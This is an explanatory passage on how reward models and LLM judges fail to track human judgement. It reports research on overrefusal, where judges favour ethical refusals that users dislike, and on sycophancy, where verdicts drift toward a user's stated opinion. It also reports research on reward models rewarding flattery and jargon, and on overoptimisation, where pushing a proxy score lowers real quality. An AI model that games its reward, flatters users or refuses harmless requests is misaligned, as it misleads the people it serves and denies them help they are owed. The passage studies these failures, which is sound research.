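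The result for sustainability is a real case of the disjunction problem. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked, so the raters were probably marking answers down for being off topic. But a reward model trained on these comparisons could just as well learn to give sustainability itself a lower score, even when someone asks how to heat a house with less gas. Similarly, the HH-RLHF raters may have disliked evasive answers, but a model could learn from their judgements to avoid expressing uncertainty.

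Whether such properties vary separately in the data depends partly on how developers generate the answers. If every pair contained two secular answers or two religious ones, developers could not learn whether people prefer secular answers, however many raters they used. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to have conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to respond. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice.

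Raters in different datasets also prefer different things. Jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favour an informal tone, which PRISM's raters dislike more than any other feature compared across the datasets. Developers often train on several datasets at once, usually without giving the reward model the source of each comparison, so the model has to fit the preferences of Reddit users and paid raters with one set of scores.

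### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Correlations can't show which property of an answer affects its score, because long answers, for example, also tend to contain more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore changed one property at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness), then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because both versions were rewrites, a difference in their scores was less likely to reflect a general effect of rewriting. In one of their examples, a plain answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis".

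Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. They differed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on about 15% of those that tested list formatting. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people usually chose it too.

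The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or somewhat less, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. If people and models had each picked the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, they would have disagreed on 50%. So the reward models chose flattery at roughly the right rate but were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. The LLM judges chose flattery 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This gap matters because LLM judges now supply much of the reward in training.

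Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these tendencies to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly tended to prefer the answer with less of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model clearly tended to score the answer with more of it higher (+0.36).

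The researchers conclude that the models exaggerate small imbalances in the data, but some exaggeration is unavoidable when we only count which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that jargon wins 54.4% of the time when nothing else differs. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the jargon version 0.18 points ahead. This gap is small but always favours jargon, so the model scores the jargon version higher in 100% of such pairs. A model can therefore favour jargon at a high rate even if it has learned the raters' preference perfectly. Better evidence of a mistake is that people shown the same pairs chose jargon much less often than the models did. Technical words may have come with better information in the original data, leading the models to reward the words themselves.

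If that is what happened, comparisons that separate the two should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. Disagreement with the majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been overrating lists or flattery before this training. The method always puts the feature in the losing answer, so it teaches the model to penalise the feature, when the aim was to make the model indifferent to it.

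### Choices that training does not reproduce

A reward model may also fail to reproduce the choices in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. Its developers had trained one version on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF, which contains about 160,800 pairs. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. HH-RLHF was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. A model might pick up the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, by accident.

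Training on HH-RLHF had much of the intended effect. With the other features held constant, the earlier version scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the later version scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. These differences are substantial, given that the later version's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

Even so, in 26% of the pairs the later version scored the rejected answer above the one the rater chose, down from 43% for the earlier version. The earlier version had also disagreed with the rater on most of these pairs, but in 8% of all pairs it had agreed and the later version did not. Disagreement was more likely when the rejected answer had attractive qualities, such as eloquence, or when the chosen one had unattractive ones, such as sexually explicit content.

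GPT-4 Turbo's labels suggest that some of the raters' choices were mistaken. It labelled 73% of the pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness that would favour either answer. In the rest, its label matched the rater's choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also scored that choice higher, but in only 34% of the pairs where both had scored the other answer higher. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model were trained separately, so their agreement against a rater is some evidence that the rater chose the less helpful or more harmful answer. It isn't conclusive, because both models learned from large amounts of text and might make the same mistakes. Revel and colleagues also found that different language models sometimes gave different labels.

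If the scores are meant to predict raters' choices, the model was wrong in all of the 26% of cases where it disagreed with the rater, but if they are meant to identify helpful and harmless answers, it may have been right in some of them. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes disagree with raters, because raters disagree with one another.

The researchers also had a language model reword about 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The only change that clearly mattered was in how positive the text sounded. When the chosen answer became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 12–13%. The effect is small, but it puts accurate warnings at a disadvantage because they often sound less positive than false reassurance.

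### What the base model contributes

When the data leave open what a reward model should respond to, the base model may determine this. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a way to look for its influence, using a question with few enough possible answers to test them all: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each of ten leading open reward models, they scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. These tokens include word fragments, emoji and pieces of code, and number about 128,000 for models built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2.

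For one small Gemma-based reward model, the highest-scoring answers included "LOVE", "felicity", "Wonder" and "HOPE". The lowest-scoring included slurs, words for violent crimes, and "blacks". The researchers found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, and they suspect harmlessness training is responsible. Raters reject hateful text, which often names the people it attacks, so a reward model could learn to give low scores to the hatred, the names, or both.

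The models also differed from one another, even when the same developer had trained them on the same comparisons. One built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while its Llama-based counterpart scored "Freedom" highest. The base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much the models' token rankings differed.

The result from a single question might be a fluke, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the test with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in slightly different words. The researchers also used lists of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

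For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal is evidence that the models were not just scoring certain words highly whatever the question. They seem to have done that with some of the other values the researchers tested. Words for loyalty and sanctity, for example, ranked higher in Gemma-based models as answers to both kinds of question, so the rankings are little evidence of whether those models favour loyalty.

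The differences in agency and communion had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, which means the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings in each group followed bell curves of the same width, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. The contrast is clearer at the top of the rankings. On average, the ten highest-ranked answers for the Gemma-based models contained five communion words (about relationships) and no agency words (about individual goals). For the Llama-based models, they contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

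Christian and colleagues then found the same split in the language models that developers had built the reward models from. They compared how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each word as an answer. The split was already present in the pretrained versions, before any training to follow instructions.

They also compared the language models using a formula from the theory of RLHF. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model makes an answer more likely in proportion to an exponential of its reward. We can run this backwards. If we imagine that someone turned Gemma into Llama by reinforcement learning, the reward they must have used is

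r(answer) = constant + k × log(Llama's probability of the answer / Gemma's probability of the answer)

where k is positive and the constant depends only on the question. Used directly, this gives extreme scores to junk. If Llama gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm is about 6.9, although neither model would ever produce the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" then came out highest, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

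These comparisons leave open how much of the difference survives training on human choices. To find out, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They used either the Skywork collection, with about 77,000 comparisons, or between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the separate Unified Feedback collection. They saved and tested a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps.

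With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilized after about a third of the training, but a gap remained. Its size depended little on which collection the comparisons came from and more on how many there were. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap.

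A reward model built from a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the Llama-based model persisted even with 106,000 comparisons, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen during training. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also have preserved the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might have moved the models further from where they started.

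The persistence of the gap is less surprising given that raters mostly compare longer answers to practical questions, and hardly any of them choose between "Love" and "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever. The loss therefore has little direct effect on how a model ranks those words, and a preference from pretraining can survive without making the model worse at predicting raters' choices. Accuracy and reassurance in the 10,000 health comparisons are a similar case, because two models fit the data equally well.

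One-word answers are limited evidence because a reward model learns from full replies, so its scores for single tokens may reflect patterns that have little to do with values. By the end of training, the top answers for the Qwen-based model included "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of the word "merchantability", which is common in software licences. Few questions have sensible one-word answers, and Llama and Gemma divide words into tokens differently, which complicates comparisons between them. In their earlier paper, Christian and colleagues used an automatic search to find high-scoring answers several tokens long, and these showed similar patterns. But these answers are still far shorter than a normal reply, and the search selects for extreme scores whether or not anyone would write the text.

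Christian and colleagues expect language models trained on these scores to show the same difference, since training favours whatever scores highest, but they did not train any to check. A patient asking about a blood pressure reading of 150/95 might hear more about family from a language model trained with one reward model and more about taking charge of her health from one trained with the other, but one-word answers can't establish this.

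## Testing reward models against human judgement

Researchers usually check a reward model on a fixed test set of answers that someone has already ranked. Such tests can measure four properties. Agreement is how often the model prefers the answer a rater preferred, in comparisons kept out of training. Stability is whether its preference survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a typo. Calibration is whether its probabilities are right. If its scores imply a 69% chance that a rater will pick the reassuring answer about blood pressure, about 69 in every 100 raters should pick it. Validity is whether the test measures the judgement its users care about. A test built from patients' votes might count the reassuring answer as correct while a test of medical accuracy counts the blunt one as correct, in which case no reward model can get this pair right on both tests.

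### Agreement and rater noise

*DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models agreed with people's votes between two answers to the same prompt. On 376 general prompts, agreement was 74% for a proprietary model and 60% for a public one. On 120 mathematics prompts, the figures were 87.5% and 71%. The test excluded ties, so it covers only cases where the voters had a preference.

A score of 74% doesn't mean that the model misjudges a quarter of the answers, because the votes are noisy too. Suppose that each label in a test comes from one rater and matches the majority's view 80% of the time. A model that always matches the majority's view will then score only 80%. Now take a model that matches it 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the raters' errors. It agrees with the label when both match the majority (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and when both depart from it (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02),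 so it scores 74%. In general,

score = m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

where m is how often the model matches the majority and q is how often the label does. Each extra point of m adds 2q − 1 points to the score, which is 0.6 here. The ten-point difference between the two models therefore shrinks to six, and it would shrink to four if labels matched the majority only 70% of the time.

The calculation holds only if the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. If the same few raters labelled both the training data and the test, the model may have learned their quirks and may depart from the majority on the same pairs. The 90% model could then score as much as 90%, ten points above a model that always matches the majority. If its errors all fell on pairs where the label was right, it would score 70%. A test with one noisy label per pair can therefore rank a worse model above a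 better one.

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking more people. If three raters each independently match the majority view 80% of the time, a vote among them matches it about 90% of the time. This helps when raters disagree because of carelessness or passing moods. But when 31% of people have a lasting preference for the blunt answer, adding votes makes the label more likely to exclude their preference.

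According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), disagreement between raters limits accuracy to between 60% and 70% on some older datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. But disagreement doesn't explain every low score. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and none reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result rose to 0.84 when they gave the models four extra signals: an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. All four signals come from the text, so the original models had missed something predictable in the raters' choices.

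### RewardBench

Another way to avoid noisy labels is to use pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason. Lambert and colleagues did this in RewardBench, which became the most widely used test of reward models. Each of its 2,985 prompts has a chosen and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing would score 50%.

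The prompts fall into four main groups. "Chat" mostly pairs answers from strong language models with answers from weak ones. "Chat Hard" includes trick pairs, such as a polished answer to a slightly different question. "Safety" tests whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a real answer when a question only sounds dangerous. "Reasoning" pairs correct code or mathematics with versions that contain mistakes. Older collections of human comparisons make up a fifth group, which counts half as much as each of the others.

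The best model in the original paper scored 89% overall. The results also suggest that noisy labels can hide large differences between models. The seven leading models ranged from 57% to 77% on Chat Hard, but from 71% to 75% on the older human comparisons. The model that scored highest on those comparisons ranked only sixth overall.

RewardBench soon became too easy for the best reward models, which scored above 95%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in the language models trained with them.

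### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder and took about 70% of its prompts from previously unpublished real conversations with chatbots, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen them. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table shows how the researchers decided which answers were correct, and how the highest-scoring model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did on each part.

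| Part (number of prompts) | What a correct answer does | How the researchers settled it | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following (160) | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule | 66.3 |
| Maths (183) | Reaches the right result | Majority voting, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
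| Safety (450) | Complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked | 96.7 |
| Focus (495) | Answers the user's actual question | The incorrect answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties (102) | Gives any one of several correct answers | The researchers checked by hand | 81.2 |

The Ties part contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The second condition matters because someone training a chatbot wouldn't want it to learn that "green" is a much better answer than "red".

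The Skywork model averaged 84.1 across the six parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malik and colleagues used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5 but did much better at maths, with 89.8. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of this fall comes from the format. A model that scores the correct answer above each incorrect one 95% of the time will score it above all three only about 86% of the time if its errors are independent (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

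Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of their picks correlated strongly with their RewardBench 2 scores (r = 0.87). The scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Across 17 training runs, reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, and high-scoring ones often failed to help if they were built from a different language model than the policy.

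The labels in RewardBench 2 mostly concern correctness, because Malik and colleagues regard preferences between pairs of answers as partly subjective. In terms of Coyne's three roles, the labels give evidence about facts or extend the designers' own judgement, and no representative group of people has authority over them. The reassuring answer about blood pressure would probably lose marks for being slightly wrong, but the test does little to measure whether a reward model prefers the kinder of two accurate answers. Requiring two language models to agree on factual accuracy removes cases where they disagree, but an error that both make can remain unless a spot check catches it.

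### Stability under irrelevant changes

A reward model can match correct labels by relying on features unrelated to correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct answer had its result in a box and every incorrect answer had it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could tell them apart by their formatting. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

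The swap was one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues made to RewardBench's prompts and answers. Some put quotation marks around the text or added a meaningless phrase. Others imitated everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases or translation into Spanish and back. A few were designed to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of correct code and "# good" to each line of incorrect code, though comments don't affect what code does. The researchers mostly applied each change to both answers and checked whether the ranking changed. Quotation marks might make both answers slightly worse, but they shouldn't affect which is better.

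The researchers tested ten leading models. Accuracy fell across model types and sizes, often below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven ordinary scoring models, the most accurate on the original text lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. Small differences on a leaderboard may therefore depend more on the format of the questions than on the models.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more stable model by adding a penalty to the loss:

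loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it helped with other changes too. On ordinary chat questions, accuracy after the changes was 82.6%, compared with 78.3% for a model trained without the penalty. On the original versions of those questions, accuracy was lower with the penalty, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%. On safety questions, the penalty reduced accuracy both before and after the changes. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because a model can be perfectly stable by giving every answer the same score.

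*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts a reversal as instability only if people would still prefer the same answer after the change. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked some of them by hand, so they can't guarantee this for every pair. People are unstable too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person can rate equivalent requests very differently. A perfectly stable reward model would therefore imitate individual raters poorly, but it might be closer to what they would say on reflection.

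Counting reversals misses smaller effects. Suppose a typo in the question reduces the probability that a reward model gives to the better answer from 95% to 55%. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures this drop for every pair and divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. It then repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen drops and recalculates the average to test whether chance could explain it. A model fails if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the user has chosen. The method covers ten kinds of change and corrects for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would otherwise have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

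This method counts any drop in the model's confidence in the labelled winner as damage. But if 69% of raters prefer that answer, a drop from 95% to 69% would make the model's prediction more accurate.

### Calibration

Accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model's confidence is correct. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves every ranking, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But the gap between the two blood pressure answers grows from 0.8 to 1.6, which raises the implied probability that a rater prefers the reassuring answer from 69% to 83%. If 69% of raters actually prefer it, the original scores are right and the doubled scores are overconfident.

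The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability, then compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted answer won:

error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − actual frequency|

Suppose half of a model's predictions average 70% and come true 60% of the time, while the other half average 90% and come true 88% of the time. The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percentage points.

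A low error isn't enough to make a model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get an error of zero by always predicting the average. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each comparison twice, once as "A beats B" and once as "B beats A". Exactly half of these statements are true, so a model that answered 50% every time would appear perfectly calibrated without being able to tell any two answers apart.

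For this reason, it helps to report calibration alongside accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), an untrained baseline was 70% accurate on RewardBench with a calibration error of 27 points, while the best model was 91% accurate with an error of 5 points. Developers can also correct the probabilities afterwards. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a test set to fit a scale and shift for the score gaps, and the calibration error on the other half was under 3 points. Both halves came from the same test set, so the correction may not suit different prompts.

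Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They turned the scores of four answers into probabilities with a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r(i)) / (sum of e^(r(j)) over all four answers)

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for the Focus and Safety parts and weakest for maths and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in those weaker areas because a small slip in a proof or in following an exact instruction can make the whole answer wrong.

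They also show that a model can correctly predict how people split on every pair and still be wrong about how opinions are spread. For example, if people split evenly on every pair, a model could predict each split correctly while wrongly assuming that there are two large opposing camps.

Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have only one correct answer, so calibration there concerns how often the model finds it. Testing whether a prediction of 69% matches a 69–31 split among people requires real human choices instead. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared the probabilities of eight LLM judges with such choices. The researchers fitted the probabilities to human comparisons, excluding ties. For seven of the judges, the error was between 2.7 and 5.8 points.

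Good calibration overall can hide opposite errors. If a judge gives each of two equally common kinds of answer a 30% chance of winning, and one wins 20% of the time and the other 40%, its average prediction is right. Researchers have to examine each kind of answer separately to find such errors.

### Whose verdict the labels record

Newer benchmarks cover more subjects, but they differ in how their labels relate to human judgement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested its models on five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, a set of 16,038 human preferences, and a set with objectively correct answers. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026) extends such tests to legal questions. It shows LLM judges each pair of answers in both orders and averages the results, because judges may favour an answer for its position.

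In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human raters and an LLM judge preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs and directly contradicted each other in only nine. But the pairs were easy, with people giving the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is little evidence about close decisions. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, but no human subjects took part in its data collection, so its scores don't directly measure how closely a model agrees with any actual group of people.

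Even where people supply the labels, a single figure for agreement doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists accuracy, correlation and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) as common ways of comparing LLM judges with people. None of these distinguishes a judge that errs at random from one that always favours the same kind of answer. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over many judgements, a consistent bias remains.

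Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found such a bias in how LLM judges treat refusals. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), where users had picked the better answer or declared a tie. A classifier with 88% accuracy sorted the answers into types, including ethical refusals, which cite harm or illegality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

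Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when judged by users, 31% when judged by GPT-4o and 27% when judged by Llama. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between users and the two models, because users declared far more ties. The next table therefore leaves out ties and gives the percentage of the remaining comparisons that each type of answer won.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
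|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| Technical refusal | 26 | 31 | 27 |
| Ethical refusal | 14 | 38 | 32 |

Users liked ethical refusals least, while both judges preferred them to technical ones. The pattern remained when Pasch controlled for an answer's length and similarity to the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal reduced it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Pasch suggests that the judges' safety training led them to favour ethical refusals.

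An overall agreement score would barely show that a judge disagrees with users about ethical refusals. There were 2,655 of these refusals, so they appeared in at most 5.3% of the pairs. A judge could disagree with users about every one and lose only about five points of accuracy. The effect could be much larger for a developer who uses the judge to train a chatbot on sensitive requests, where refusals are common.

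Pasch doesn't say whether the users or the judges were right, and the votes can't show which, because the voters were the people who had made the requests. Someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's phone will probably dislike a refusal, but the neighbour doesn't get to vote. Always siding with the users would be dangerous, as Movva and colleagues found when they trained a reward model on votes from this site. Users may still be right to mark down a chatbot that lectures them about a harmless question. To find out who was right, researchers would have to separate the requests that deserve a refusal from those that don't, without relying on the votes. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are also old models by 2026 standards, and newer judges may treat refusals differently.

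### Moral verdicts under changes of wording and order

Moral questions often have no agreed answer to compare a model's verdicts with, but researchers can still test whether those verdicts are stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models decided whether to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or to give no verdict. The researchers then had another model rewrite the dilemmas while keeping the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the conflict.

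Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models changed 4–13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in a more neutral first person, altered 24.3% of verdicts. These versions also removed the forum's jargon, so the point of view wasn't the only thing that changed. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, especially when the model had originally blamed no one.

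Some of the other edits added short remarks. Narrators received more blame when they mentioned that they had reacted this way before, and often when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong. A good judge might not ignore such remarks, though a history of similar outbursts is much stronger evidence than a narrator's confidence in his own innocence.

The arrangement of the task had the largest effect. The researchers varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where in the prompt the instructions appeared. The two prompts that asked for a fixed label produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. When a prompt with no instructions was added to the comparison, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases. Part of that drop may come from sorting free-form advice into categories, because two people who sorted answers by hand agreed on only 66% of those they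 checked.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. A simulated user described a choice and gave one reason for it and one against. Reversing the order of the reasons changed 13–22% of the judgements, depending on the model. Giving both reasons in one message instead of two changed 10–24% of them. When the user stated an opinion, the models' judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average, and the reasons they gave shifted too. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had little effect.

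Tennant and colleagues minimized randomness but couldn't eliminate it, and repeating the conversations with different random seeds was too expensive, so some of the changes may be due to chance. They also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, where small influences are most likely to change the answer. Changes would probably be less frequent in clear cases. The test measures consistency, not correctness. A model that always recommended the first option mentioned in the original dilemma would be perfectly consistent, whatever the reasons against that option.

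These results concern language models that give verdicts in words, and reward models that output only a score may behave differently. The results also don't show that the models are less stable than people, because that comparison would require people's verdicts on the same variations. The order effect is still a practical problem for a developer who uses a language model as a judge. The developer can ask for a verdict in both orders and average the two, as *LegalRewardBench* does, but if the verdicts conflict, the average is a tie and the developer still has to decide which answer to reward.

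## Whether scores still follow human judgement under optimisation

Developers optimise against a reward model by keeping the answers it scores highest or training the policy to write more like them, so its scores affect which answers it judges, unlike in a benchmark. This favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model that agrees with people on almost every test pair may therefore agree with them much less often about the answers that optimisation produces.

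### How selection favours errors

Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. "True quality" here means whatever the scores are supposed to measure, such as the approval of most raters. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

expected quality above average = score above average × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

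When the variances of quality and error are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This kind of error makes high scores overstate quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so it can't explain why quality sometimes falls as scores rise.

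Quality can fall when optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data. Suppose that longer answers about blood pressure are usually more informative, up to 200 words. A reward model may learn that longer is better, which is right for every answer in the test set but no longer holds if the policy learns to write 2,000 words. The test set couldn't have revealed the problem, because the policy wasn't writing such answers when developers collected the set. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of error accounts for most of the decline in their experiments.

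### The curves for selection and reinforcement learning

Measuring the decline with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

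They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the proxy picks the top-scoring answer out of n. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 answers gives 1.8. The curves use its square root, d, which we can call drift:

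best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and have to be fitted separately for each method.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve gives a gain of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at d = 2. The gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and reaches zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than before optimisation. Beyond d = 10 they are worse. The proxy score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

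These round numbers are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 by selection would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, a drift of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results from 1,000 to 60,000.

The second curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, and the gain returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The formula can't be right for very small d, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. Reinforcement learning drifted far more than selection for the same improvement, so drift is not a fair way to compare the two. The methods looked similar when compared by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

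Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same drift.

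### What later work confirms and revises

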